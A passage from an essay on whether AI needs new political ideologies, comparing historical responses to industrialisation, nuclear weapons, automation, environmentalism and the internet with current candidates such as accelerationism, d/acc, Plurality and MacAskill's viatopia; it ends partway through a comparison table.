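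Leo wanted the law to help as many workers as possible become owners. He considered joining a union a natural right that the state could not abolish, though he urged Catholics to form their own unions. He thought the state should intervene when a harm could not be prevented otherwise, but only as far as the harm required. He preferred to leave working hours and safety to boards or associations. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's entry on *Rerum Novarum*, Leo applied old doctrines to modern conditions, which is close to what absorption means.

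Leo XIII's influence on legislation is harder to trace. In 1907 an Australian judge, H. B. Higgins, set a minimum wage that would keep a labourer's family in "frugal comfort", and historians have often suspected that he took the idea from Leo. John A. Ryan, an American priest who wrote *A Living Wage* (1906), helped to draft Minnesota's minimum-wage law of 1913. Later popes wrote their own encyclicals, up to Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on AI.

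### Soviet communism

The Bolsheviks, who seized power in Russia in November 1917, took their aim of common ownership from Marx, but much of their method was new. Vladimir Lenin had argued in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) that workers left to themselves would only form trade unions, so a disciplined party of professional revolutionaries had to lead them. In January 1918 the Bolsheviks shut down the elected Constituent Assembly after one sitting. Their party soon ruled alone, and from 1928 it ran the economy through five-year plans. Marx had written very little about how to run a one-party state or a planned economy. Communists still used socialist language, but party rule had become so central to their ideology that they and the Social Democrats were now enemies.

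Industry alone cannot explain the revolution, because roughly four-fifths of Russians were peasants. The historian Leopold Haimson argued in the 1960s that strikes were growing so fast between 1912 and 1914 that the cities were heading for a crisis even without a war. Other historians think the monarchy could have survived if it had stayed out of the First World War, which killed around two million Russian soldiers and left the cities short of bread. The war clearly affected the outcome. Soldiers in the capital joined the 1917 revolution, although most of the army had obeyed orders to put down the one in 1905.

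### Fascism

Fascism partly grew out of socialism. Benito Mussolini edited the Italian Socialist Party's newspaper until 1914, when he came out in favour of joining the First World War and the party expelled him. Crooked Timber's *Social Democracy and Fascism as Cousins-German* (2006) describes a similar path among the followers of Georges Sorel, a French writer who hoped to overthrow capitalism through general strikes. Sorel thought the masses needed a "myth" to move them to act, and some of his followers decided that the nation made a better myth than the strike. Fascists also competed with socialists by promising ordinary people economic security.

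Fascists took the idea of the nation from nationalism and mass politics from the left. They added the cult of a leader, praise of violence and the promise of national rebirth, and the Nazis made race central. Fascists left most firms in private hands but claimed the right to direct them. Unlike earlier nationalists, they had their own answer to who should get what, putting members of the nation or race first. Fascism therefore has a good claim to be a full ideology with a new core.

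The causes of fascism's rise differed between countries. Mussolini took power in 1922, seven years before the Depression began, in a country where more people worked on farms than in factories. Resentful veterans, anger at the peace treaties and landowners who paid armed squads to break farm workers' unions explain his rise better than industrialisation does. Germany fits an economic explanation more closely. The Nazis won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932, when more than five million Germans were out of work. But mass unemployment did not bring fascists to power everywhere. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed by 1933, and Americans had just elected Franklin Roosevelt.

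In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (2013), the economic historians Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke compared elections across many countries. They found that the Depression helped the far right most where it lasted, where democracy was young and where extremist parties already existed. Industrial society may have made fascism possible, but war and depression seem to be a much better explanation of where it won.

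### Polanyi's double movement

The economic historian Karl Polanyi thought the market was a common cause of the wars and the Depression. In *The Great Transformation* (1944) he argued that a fully self-regulating market has to treat labour, land and money as goods like any other, although nobody produces them for sale. Labour and land are people's lives and surroundings, so when prices alone decide what happens to them, people lose their livelihoods and communities, and they organise to protect themselves. Polanyi called the expansion of markets and the resistance to it the "double movement".

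Factory laws, unions and tariffs were part of the resistance, but they also made markets work less smoothly. By the 1920s governments were trying to protect their citizens and keep their currencies tied to gold, and often could not do both. Fascists offered to end the deadlock by abolishing democracy. A writer in The New York Review of Books points out that Polanyi, with almost a century more history to draw on than Marx, saw that fascism was more likely than a workers' revolution. Polanyi hoped for socialism. URPE's *The Elusive Karl Polanyi* (2017) explains that the "great transformation" of his title meant a democratic society taking conscious control of the market, which had yet to happen.

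Polanyi noticed that Victorian Britain, Bismarck's Germany, republican France and imperial Austria had passed quite similar factory and insurance laws under governments with very different beliefs. This favours the absorption view, because if people of all parties arrive at accident insurance, it can't depend on any new doctrine. But his theory of the double movement does little to explain why protection took such different forms under Roosevelt, Hitler and the Swedish Social Democrats, who all came to power within a year of one another during the same slump.

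### Was social democracy a new ideology?

The political scientist Sheri Berman argues in *The Primacy of Politics* (2006) that ideas explain much of the difference. Classical liberals wanted to leave markets alone, and orthodox Marxists were waiting for capitalism to fail. Social democrats believed in what she calls the primacy of politics, the idea that people could use a democratic state to control capitalism without abolishing it. They also appealed to the whole community, not just one class. In her view, this makes social democracy an ideology in its own right, and the one that won the twentieth century. Dissent's *Recovering the Age of Social Democracy* highlights her most provocative claim, that fascists also believed in the primacy of politics, although they rejected democracy.

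Events in 1932 support her. That year German trade unions proposed public works that would employ a million people. Rudolf Hilferding, the Social Democrats' leading economist, objected that the plan was inflationary and contradicted Marx. The party never really adopted it, while the Nazis campaigned on their own jobs programme. In Sweden, Social Democrats took office the same year and soon made a deal with the farmers' party to fund public works at normal wages. Both parties had Marxist origins, so a difference in ideas could matter a great deal, although the Swedes also faced easier economic and political conditions.

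Berman also argues that the welfare states of post-war Europe were social democratic rather than a stronger version of liberalism. This is harder to accept, because Bismarck and Lloyd George had passed the early laws. William Beveridge, whose 1942 report became the blueprint for Britain's welfare state, was a Liberal, as was John Maynard Keynes, and Christian Democrats built much of West Germany's welfare state. Hobhouse had already argued in 1911 that property rights depend on the common good.

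Welfare state laws therefore look like absorption, since people in at least four traditions found reasons for them in their own principles. Social democracy is harder to classify. Its supporters have a full programme, but equality and community were already at the core of socialism, so by Freeden's scheme it is probably a rebuilt tradition. Berman has a stronger case about who put the ideas into practice, since in Sweden that took an organised party that believed in political action.

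### Two lessons from the same history

People who think existing traditions can cope with AI will find much support in this period. Liberals, conservatives, socialists and Catholics all found ways to justify pensions, unions and limits on the market without giving up their central beliefs. The regimes in Moscow, Rome and Berlin that tried to build society on new foundations killed millions. On this view, their record is a reason to be wary of calls for a new political philosophy.

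The same history also supports the opposite lesson, because adaptation took at least two generations. Germany's first insurance law came half a century after Britain's first effective Factory Act, and Britain's followed 28 years later. Governments also seldom acted without pressure. Bismarck feared the Social Democrats, and Lloyd George had a new Labour Party on his left. Good laws did not guarantee a good outcome either, since Germany was the first country to insure its workers and the Nazis still came to power there.

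How much of the catastrophe can be blamed on slow adaptation depends on what caused it. If Polanyi was right that unprotected markets led to the world wars and fascism, the delay did enormous harm. It did much less if communism and fascism owed more to the First World War, and that war had mainly diplomatic and military causes. The evidence from Russia and Italy suggests that the war mattered more, while the evidence from Germany is mixed.

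The two lessons are partly compatible, since old principles were good enough to justify the reforms, but new doctrines appeared anyway, and many of the reforms needed mass movements to pass. The pace of adaptation is the most worrying part of the comparison with AI, because traditions that need fifty years to adapt could easily be too late if AI changes society as quickly as Schneier and Sanders expect.

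## 1945 to 2015: nuclear weapons, automation, the environment and the internet

Industrialisation is only one case, and the French Revolution makes it hard to learn from. Between 1945 and 2015, people claimed at least four more times that a technological change had made existing political thought obsolete. None of these changes transformed society as much as industrialisation did, so we can learn little from them about what a change on that scale would do, but they help us judge how far to trust such claims.

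### Nuclear weapons and world government

The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* traces the nuclear debate to "Modern Man Is Obsolete", an August 1945 essay by the American editor Norman Cousins. Cousins became a leader of the world federalists, who wanted nations to hand their armies and major weapons to a world government, much as the American states had given up powers to a federal one. In 1949 more than a hundred members of the US House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, backed a resolution to develop the United Nations into a world federation. Support collapsed after the Korean War began in 1950.

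The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the case again in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Albert Einstein endorsed shortly before he died. "We have to learn to think in a new way," it declared, because a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Russell welcomed a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but only as a first step. He thought that if war broke out, both sides would build the bombs again because each would expect to lose without them. In his view, the only real solution was to abolish war, which would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". One of the eleven signatories, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, qualified this in a note saying that all nations would have to consent to the limits.

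Governments chose deterrence instead. The American strategist Bernard Brodie had argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars rather than win them. He agreed with Russell that nobody could win a nuclear war, but he concluded that each side should keep enough weapons to retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union later signed the kind of agreements that Russell had considered inadequate, including a partial test ban in 1963, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and limits on missiles in 1972. Pugwash's *London launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* recounts how the manifesto led to a conference of scientists in 1957 and a permanent organisation. Pugwash is now best known for helping to prepare arms-control treaties.

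No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which suggests that sovereign states could cope without a new political philosophy. But some of this may have been luck, since the world came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Russell predicted that treaties would fail in a war between the great powers, and no such war has yet tested his prediction. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

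The manifesto was also badly suited to starting an ideology. Its signatories tried to avoid wording that would please one side more than the other. This was a sensible way to get communists and anti-communists to sign the same document, but by Freeden's definition an ideology needs groups that compete to control policy.

### Automation and the guaranteed income

In March 1964 a group of American writers, economists and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It covered revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", meaning computers combined with self-regulating machines. Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* names the economist Robert Theobald as one of three people who prepared the memorandum. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed Russell's manifesto, also signed the memorandum.

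The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) worried mostly about how people would get an income. Industrial economies distribute purchasing power mainly through wages. If machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour, people without jobs could not afford the goods, so factories would stand idle and more people would lose their jobs. The committee concluded that the industrial system was "no longer viable". It wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, and called for a "new science of political economy".

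The committee had some evidence for this. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1961, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. The committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official figure. It calculated that private industry, through its own efforts, had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962.

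Radicals and conservatives both objected. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted most of the analysis but denied that capitalism could solve the problem. Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* mockingly summarised the plan as paying people who do no work.

Unemployment then fell, from an average of 5.2 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969. Congress had cut taxes a few weeks before the memorandum appeared, and spending on the Vietnam War later added to demand. The committee had estimated that national output must grow by $30 billion a year just to stop unemployment from rising, and by a further $40 billion to $60 billion to reduce it to an acceptable level. It doubted that demand could keep up. In current prices, output grew by nearly $60 billion in 1965 and about $70 billion in 1966. A national commission on automation reported in 1966 that weak demand, rather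 than machines, had caused most of the unemployment.

The committee was more accurate about who would suffer. It pointed out that Black Americans were regularly more than twice as likely as white Americans to be unemployed, and the ratio stayed close to two for most of the next fifty years. Its wider argument depended on machines being able to replace nearly all workers, which the machines of 1964 could not do.

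The guaranteed income also had supporters in other traditions. In 1962 the free-market economist Milton Friedman proposed a "negative income tax", which would pay poor people part of the gap between their income and a set threshold. President Richard Nixon, a Republican, proposed a minimum income for families with children in 1969. The House passed it, but the Senate did not. In 1975 Congress instead created a tax credit for low earners. Only people with jobs could receive it, so it kept the link between work and income that the committee had wanted to break.

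The committee's principles were less new than its economics. It based its "public philosophy" on the belief, from the American Declaration of Independence, that governments exist to make possible "life, liberty, and the pursuit of happiness".

### Bell's "end of ideology"

The sociologist Daniel Bell, a member of the 1966 commission, had argued in *The End of Ideology* (1960) that the great ideologies of the nineteenth century, Marxism in particular, had lost their power to persuade in the West. He thought Western intellectuals now broadly agreed on a welfare state, a mixed economy, decentralised power and competition between parties. If he was right, automation was mostly a problem for economists and administrators. Bell made an exception for Asia and Africa, where he saw new ideologies of nationalism and development taking shape.

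Another sociologist, C. Wright Mills, replied the same year that the end of ideology was itself the ideology of complacent people. Freeden's definition supports Mills, because ideas that people use to justify existing arrangements are still an ideology when few people dispute them. The agreement didn't last long. By 1970 the United States had a student left, a Black Power movement and a women's liberation movement, and Margaret Thatcher in 1979 and Ronald Reagan in 1980 won office by attacking much of the post-war consensus.

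Bell later protested that he had only described the exhaustion of old ideologies and had expected young people to look for new ones. He was largely right about revolutionary Marxism in the West. But his contemporaries mistook a quiet decade for a permanent settlement, and their mistake is a reason to doubt claims today that political thought has stopped changing. Most of the new movements grew out of conflicts over race, sex and war, with technology playing a smaller part.

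### Environmental damage and ecologism

The environmental movement responded to technology. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model to link industrial output, resources, pollution, food and population. In the model, solving one problem made another worse. For instance, doubling the available resources raised output and therefore pollution. The team concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years.

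Carter (2012) explains in *Green political thought* that most of the report's claims about resources proved inaccurate, because people found new reserves of oil, gas and minerals. The discovery of problems such as ozone depletion and climate change helped the basic idea of limits survive, but it was not clear what politics followed from that idea. In the 1970s the American writers Robert Heilbroner and William Ophuls reluctantly concluded that only a strong central authority could make people consume less. The West German Greens instead combined ecological responsibility with grassroots democracy, social justice and non-violence in their 1983 programme, and most green parties later adopted these "four pillars". Carter admits that the last three do not obviously follow from the first.

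The British political theorist Andrew Dobson did the most to argue that green politics was a new ideology. Dobson (2014) recalls teaching liberalism, Marxism and anarchism at Oxford and wondering why the textbooks had no chapter on ecology. In *Green Political Thought* (1990) he separated *environmentalism*, which manages environmental problems one at a time, from *ecologism*. Ecologism's two core beliefs are that a finite planet limits economic growth and that nature has value whether or not it is useful to people (*ecocentrism*). A socialist could easily be an environmentalist but, in Dobson's view, could not accept ecologism without fundamentally changing socialism.

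Liberals were the most willing to argue with him. The philosopher Mark Sagoff had already argued in 1988 that liberals need neutral institutions but can still support laws based on a moral view of nature. Liberals also want people to be free to choose how to live. Because nobody knows what future people will value, liberals have a reason to leave them as wide a range of natural environments as possible.

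Dobson (2007), in *Ecologism and other ideologies*, replies with an example from the Dutch theorist Marcel Wissenburg. A sustainable world could be a global Holland "stuffed with cows, grain and greenhouses", or a global Manhattan without Central Park. Liberals who want sustainability must decide which kind of world to sustain, and Dobson thinks this would commit them to a view of the good life that is incompatible with liberalism. This seems too strong, since liberal governments already protect national parks and historic buildings without giving up liberalism. His case for a conflict with liberalism is stronger for greens who would heavily restrict travel and consumption for nature's own sake, because few liberals would accept that reason.

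Others have questioned whether ecologism is a full ideology. Mathew Humphrey's *Green Ideology* (2013) asks whether it is thin enough for fuller rivals to take over, and suggests that its radical version may be increasingly marginal. *Modular ideology* treats ecology as one part of a wider "New Politics". Carter thinks the two core ideas, together with principles from other doctrines, are enough to make ecologism an ideology in its own right. Greens have some economic policies of their own, such as a steady-state economy in which population and wealth stay constant. But their ideas about justice and democracy come largely from socialists and anarchists, so ecologism probably falls between thin and full.

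In *Ecocentrism*, a 2010 reply to the writer Paul Kingsnorth, Dobson says that by 2007 he no longer felt sure that ecocentrism was essential to ecologism, because environmentalists had mostly stopped talking about it. He now thought the real question was how people would adapt to using less energy.

Green parties have lasted much better than ecocentrism. The West German Greens entered parliament in 1983 with 5.6 per cent of the vote. They governed in coalition from 1998 to 2005, and again from 2021 to 2025 after winning 14.8 per cent, their best result. They compromised some of their principles in government. In 1999 the Green foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, supported NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, although non-violence was one of the party's pillars.

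In October 2026, about a month before New Zealand's general election, *RNZ-Reid Research poll* (McCulloch, 2026) put the Greens there at 14.8 per cent as well. That month Britain's Green leader, Zack Polanski, challenged Labour for the former prime minister Keir Starmer's seat, according to *Can left-wing 'eco-populist' Zack Polanski ride his Green Party's surge* (Ronald, 2026). Soon afterwards, *Polanski's polling numbers plummet after 'bruising' month* (McKeon, 2026) reported that 52 per cent of the public viewed him unfavourably, amid a row over a party policy on Zionism. The party is no longer only about the environment if it can lose support over Zionism.

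### The internet, from Barlow to the Pirates

On 8 February 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a telecommunications law that made it a crime to make "indecent" material available to children online. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, responded the same day with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). He told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather". He argued that internet users had never consented to their rule, and that laws about property and identity did not apply online because they were based on matter, which did not exist there. He said users would form their own social contract.

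Barlow's principles were those of classical liberalism. He took the idea of government by consent from the American Declaration of Independence and accused Congress of insulting the dreams of Jefferson, Mill and Madison. Existing law also solved his immediate problem when, in 1997, the US Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules under the First Amendment, which dates from 1791.

Barlow's larger claim failed because users, companies and servers all have physical locations. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching its auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and China built a national system of filters. In Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*, Barlow still thought events supported his view. He cited file sharing, which had survived Hollywood's lawsuits, but conceded that online freedom depended on activists.

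The British academics Barbrook and Cameron (1995) had already named this outlook in *The Californian Ideology*, describing it as a mixture of the hippies' New Left and the free-market New Right. Its followers expected computers to produce both an "electronic agora", where everyone could speak freely, and an "electronic marketplace", where anyone could get rich. Barbrook and Cameron thought these visions conflicted, and that believers avoided the conflict by assuming technology would deliver both. They also noted that the American government had paid for most of the internet's first twenty years. In an interview, *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), Barbrook says the same mixture has reappeared around cryptocurrency and AI.

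Pirate parties made internet freedom an election platform. Activists founded the first in Sweden in 2006 to reform copyright and protect privacy. When a court convicted the men behind the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay in 2009, the party gained 9,000 members in a day, according to ECFR's *Are Pirate Parties relevant to European politics?*. Similar parties soon spread across Europe.

| Country | Best result | Later result in the same kind of election |
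| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | 7.1% (European Parliament, 2009) | 2.2% (2014) |
| Germany | 8.9% (Berlin state, 2011) | 1.7% (2016) |
| Iceland | 14.5% (national, 2016) | 3.0% (2024) |
| Czech Republic | 10.8% (national, 2017) | about 9% (2025, with some Greens on the list) |

Kies and Dumont (2025) describe a general decline of Pirate parties, in which Iceland's lost all its seats in 2024 and Luxembourg's entered a deep internal crisis. The Czech party has recovered, but it was always unusual. Maskarinec (2020) found that it did best in larger towns with younger people and low unemployment, and gained support in areas that had long voted for the right.

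Otjes (2020), in *All on the same boat?*, analysed surveys of 43,786 people in 11 countries and found that distrust of politics was the main reason for supporting the Pirates. Most Pirate voters were therefore probably not converts to a new doctrine, and such voters can easily move to another protest party. The German Pirates let members propose and debate policy online, but Prospect's *Who are the Pirates?* found that the party lacked clear views on big issues. Established parties meanwhile took over much of the Pirates' agenda. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, steered the European Union's 2016 data-protection law through the European Parliament.

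### Why ecologism lasted

On the scale of novelty, the doctrines come out roughly as follows.

| Case | Doctrine | Step on the scale | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | World federalism | Thin ideology | Faded after 1950, while states signed arms treaties |
| Automation | Guaranteed income | New policy inside existing traditions | Failed in the US Senate, though the idea survives |
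| Environment | Ecologism | Thin ideology that has partly filled out | Parties in many parliaments and some governments |
| Internet | Cyber-libertarianism | Liberalism rebuilt around the same core | Survives in the technology industry |
| Internet | Pirate politics | Thin ideology | Mostly in decline |

One lasting ideology in four cases does not give a success rate, because the cases are hand-picked, well-known episodes in which prominent people demanded new thinking. Other cases, such as the contraceptive pill and feminism, or electricity and the car, might give a different count. The cases also overlap, since many of the first German Greens came from protests against nuclear power and nuclear missiles.

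Ecologism probably survived mainly because other traditions found it hard to absorb. Liberals could defend free speech online and conservatives could propose a minimum income without giving up much. Limits to growth were harder to accept, because liberals and socialists had both promised voters a share of a growing economy. World federalists asked for an even bigger sacrifice, but voters in one country cannot elect a world government, whereas a Green minister can close a power station. The environmental problem also persisted. American unemployment fell within five years of the Triple Revolution memorandum, while carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has risen every year since scientists began measuring it continuously in 1958.

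## 2016 onwards: the claim that AI needs new doctrines, and the candidates

With AI, people began to argue again that a new technology had made existing political thought obsolete. The best-known version comes from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who draws an analogy with industrialisation. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he writes that feudalism, monarchy and traditional religion could not manage industrial cities, millions of uprooted workers or a constantly changing economy. People had to invent new models, including liberal democracy, communist dictatorship and fascism, and needed more than a century of wars and revolutions to find out which worked. He counts child labour, the First World War and the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 among what he calls the "tuition fees".

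Harari (2018), in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, concludes that AI and biotechnology will probably require "fresh visions" too. He thinks liberals used to settle conflicts by promising everyone more from a growing economy, but that this will no longer work because growth now depends on the inventions that disrupt people's lives. He also expects many people to lose their economic usefulness, and with it their political power. In a Penguin interview that year, *Are politicians doing enough to prepare the world for the 21st Century?*, he described politics as a struggle over land in ancient times, over machines in the last two centuries and over data from now on. But a struggle over who owns data is still about ownership, and liberals and socialists have long had views on that.

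### What the history supports

Harari's argument is strongest when he talks about regimes. In 1830 few British adults could vote and no government insured its workers, so a state with a mass electorate and a welfare system was a new model.

His argument is weaker on ideas, since Locke and Smith had set out most of liberalism's core before there were many factories. The older models also adapted better than he suggests. Bismarck introduced social insurance on behalf of a monarch, and Leo XIII found grounds for a living wage in Catholic doctrine. Communism and fascism both first took power in mainly agricultural countries shaken by the First World War, so they were not simply experiments in running an industrial society.

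The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib read the history almost the opposite way in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). They say the first industrial nations were already liberal, and that property rights, free contracts and democracy then prevented the crisis Marx predicted. This is about half right for Britain, which had secure property and a parliament but hardly any democracy until industrial workers demanded it.

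Harari supplies some of the best evidence against a clean break with existing traditions. He recalls that liberalism seemed finished in 1914, in the 1930s and again when communism was spreading between the 1950s and 1970s. It survived each time, he argues, because liberals absorbed their rivals' best ideas, including welfare programmes. He lists another reinvention of liberalism as one possible future, along with a return to religion and nationalism and a new story that goes beyond liberty and equality. His "fresh visions" could therefore be a reinvented liberalism.

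He has since become more doubtful about historical comparisons. He told a London audience that people usually compare AI with earlier technologies to play it down, although AI, unlike a printing press, can make decisions by itself (*Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, The Nerve, 2026). If he is right, industrialisation is a less reliable guide to how AI will affect politics. Even if AI is a bigger shock than industrialisation was, it would not necessarily produce more new doctrines, because it may not create a large new class of supporters for them, as factories did for socialism.

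### Up-wing and down-wing politics

Several groups have meanwhile offered their own doctrines. The oldest dates from 1973, when the Iranian-American writer F. M. Esfandiary, later known as FM-2030, published a manifesto for "up-wingers", who accept "no human predicament as permanent". He called both the left and the right "down" because they tried only to improve life within limits such as ageing and death.

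Thomas follows the idea to the present in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (2025). Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska turned it into a political axis in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), with technological risk-takers at the top and cautious environmentalists at the bottom. Thomas also draws on Dan Zimmer, who traces both wings to cybernetics, the post-war study of self-regulating systems. Up-wingers learned from it that living things and machines both process information, so intelligence might outgrow the human body. Down-wingers learned that people are part of complex systems they cannot fully understand or control.

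Thomas sides with the down-wingers. He thinks up-wingers treat technology as a way out of politics, and that this makes them useful to people with power. He sorts the ideas now popular with technology billionaires under hierarchy (ranking people by intelligence), exit (escaping taxes, states and eventually Earth) and scale (using the enormous number of possible future people to make present injustices look small). His example of scale is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that 10²⁹ potential lives are lost for every second we delay settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way. He also connects up-wing thought to neoreaction, whose followers want to replace democratic states with privately owned autocracies run by chief executives or monarchs. Of these doctrines, neoreaction breaks most sharply with liberalism, though rule by one owner is much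 older than liberalism.

The charge that up-wing politics helps the far right applies better to some of its rich adherents than to the idea itself. Thomas himself notes that the scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, who anticipated much of it, were socialists, the biologist Julian Huxley was a liberal, and the sociologist James Hughes is a social democrat. An idea compatible with so many political programmes looks thin in the way nationalism does.

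Up-wingers do have a new idea about political membership. Fuller imagines a "Republic of Humanity" that humans, animals and machines could all join or be expelled from, depending on their capacity to assert themselves. Few liberals could accept this, since it would exclude the people who most need rights. Down-wing politics overlaps heavily with ecologism and, Thomas admits, has little influence. He ends by advising down-wingers to reject the up/down axis altogether.

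### Accelerationism, effective and defensive

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos". Its followers argue that the laws of thermodynamics favour structures that capture and use more energy, that markets and AI do this well, and that people should therefore stop resisting and build AI as fast as possible. The founders said they had no particular loyalty to biological life, so they would accept machines as humanity's successors. Even if the physics is right, the conclusion does not follow, because a process can obey the laws of thermodynamics and still be worth stopping, as cancer is.

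The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He claims that more technology can solve any material problem and, as Thomas notes, lists sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle as enemies. Andreessen is more specific than e/acc about who gets what. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, leaving the rest for everyone else. He also rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would make people dependent on the state.

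Nordhaus's figure is an average for the United States in the second half of the twentieth century, when wages mostly rose with output. Allen's figures show that wages lagged far behind output in Britain during Engels' pause. Whether the other 98 per cent reaches workers therefore depends on the period and on what governments do. Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one, and says it has adherents on the left and right. But his belief in free markets and light regulation would have been familiar to Victorian liberals.

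Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied a month later with defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He likes technological progress but thinks the kind of technology matters as much as the speed. Some inventions, such as engineered viruses, make attack easier, while others, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, make defence easier. Where defence is easy, people don't need a powerful ruler to protect them. Buterin's example is Switzerland, where mountains helped small communities stay free. He wants societies to invest heavily in defensive technology so that they can survive dangerous inventions without a world government.

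Superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at everything, is the hard case for d/acc, because defenders might have no answer to it. In January 2025 Buterin suggested holding AI developers and users liable for harm. If that was not enough, he suggested that international bodies be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. That is a reasonable precaution, but it gives a few institutions more power over industry than any government has today, which is hard to reconcile with decentralisation. D/acc is closer to a policy than a rival ideology, since Buterin's original essay explained how libertarians, effective altruists and public health advocates could each adopt it without giving up their own philosophies.

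### Plurality

*Plurality* (2024) is a book by the economist Glen Weyl, Taiwan's first digital minister Audrey Tang and dozens of online contributors. Its core concept is cooperation between people who differ. Weyl and Tang reject both rule by AI-assisted experts and the libertarian hope of escaping government. They think of people as members of many overlapping groups, each of which should have some say in its own affairs.

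In 2015 Taiwan's government used a program called Polis to help decide how to regulate Uber. Participants wrote short statements and voted on one another's, but could not reply, which discouraged quarrels. The software grouped people who voted alike and highlighted the statements that won support in every group. Several of these, such as a requirement for proper insurance, were included in the rules.

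Plurality also includes *quadratic funding*, a method for distributing public money. If people give amounts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on to a project, the project receives (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)², and a public fund pays the difference. A hundred people who give $1 each bring the project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 brings it only $100. The method favors projects with many supporters, so a rich donor cannot easily dominate. But anyone who can pass as a hundred people can turn $100 into $10,000, and AI makes convincing fake people much cheaper to produce.

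Unlike most of its rivals, Plurality has been tried on real decisions. Its ideas about overlapping groups are close to those of the American philosopher John Dewey and the English pluralists of the early twentieth century. It offers little guidance on tax rates or pensions.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

The philosopher Will MacAskill, who helped found the effective altruism movement, wants a goal that people could share without agreeing on the ideal society. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), he first rejects two alternatives. Utopians aim at a perfect society, but each generation's idea of perfection has looked bad to its descendants. Others follow the philosopher Karl Popper and solve the most urgent problem, then the next. MacAskill thinks this will not be enough when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once, because people will have to choose between goals such as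 curing disease sooner and making AI safer.

MacAskill proposes aiming for *viatopia*, an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A society can do this without knowing its final goal, just as a teenager with no career in mind can still see that a good education will help. MacAskill borrows Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want, and suggests equivalents for whole societies, including material abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society to steer, such as keeping options open and holding debates in which better arguments tend to win. His essay does not settle who should get what or who counts as a member of society. *Better Futures*, his longer series, covers AI rights, space governance and collective decision-making.

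Goldstein and Salib object to the formal definition, under which a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They imagine two strategies:

- A small group with good morals seizes power, ends democracy and steers society indefinitely. This has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success yields 50 per cent of the best possible value.
- Society keeps its markets and democracy. This is certain to work and yields 45 per cent.

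If a failed coup is worth nothing, attempting one has an expected value of 0.2 × 50 = 10 per cent, far below the liberal route's 45 per cent. Yet only the coup offers any chance of reaching viatopia. Goldstein and Salib say they cannot tell which strategy a viatopian should choose, or whether the answer would change if the liberal route yielded only 15 per cent.

This is a good objection to treating the threshold as a target, because people who maximise their chance of crossing a line may prefer a long shot to a safe result just below it. The objection is much weaker against MacAskill's wider view, because a small group that ruled forever would destroy the open options and public debate on his list, and because he could compare expected values, as Goldstein and Salib do.

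Goldstein and Salib make a more fundamental criticism of the *long reflection*, the suggestion by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend a long time, perhaps many centuries, working out what a good future would be. They point out that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. A society that wanted to finish thinking before the world changed would therefore have to stop growth, which would be illiberal. If the long reflection just means open debate, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries. A superintelligent AI might do all the thinking in an hour, but then somebody must either force people to accept its conclusions or let it argue for them like anyone else.

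MacAskill can answer part of this, because he wanted to delay irreversible steps, such as locking in values or spreading to other stars, and ordinary growth on Earth need not be irreversible. But somebody would still have to spend centuries stopping every country and company from launching a settlement ship, and no liberal state has that power.

### Where the candidates fall on the scale

| Candidate | Who gets what | Who decides | Who belongs | Step on the scale |
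| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up-wing politics | No agreed rule, since technology will bring abundance | No agreed answer | Enhanced humans, perhaps machines | Thin ideology |
| Effective accelerationism | Whatever markets deliver | Firms, with almost no regulation | Any intelligence, human or not | Thin ideology |
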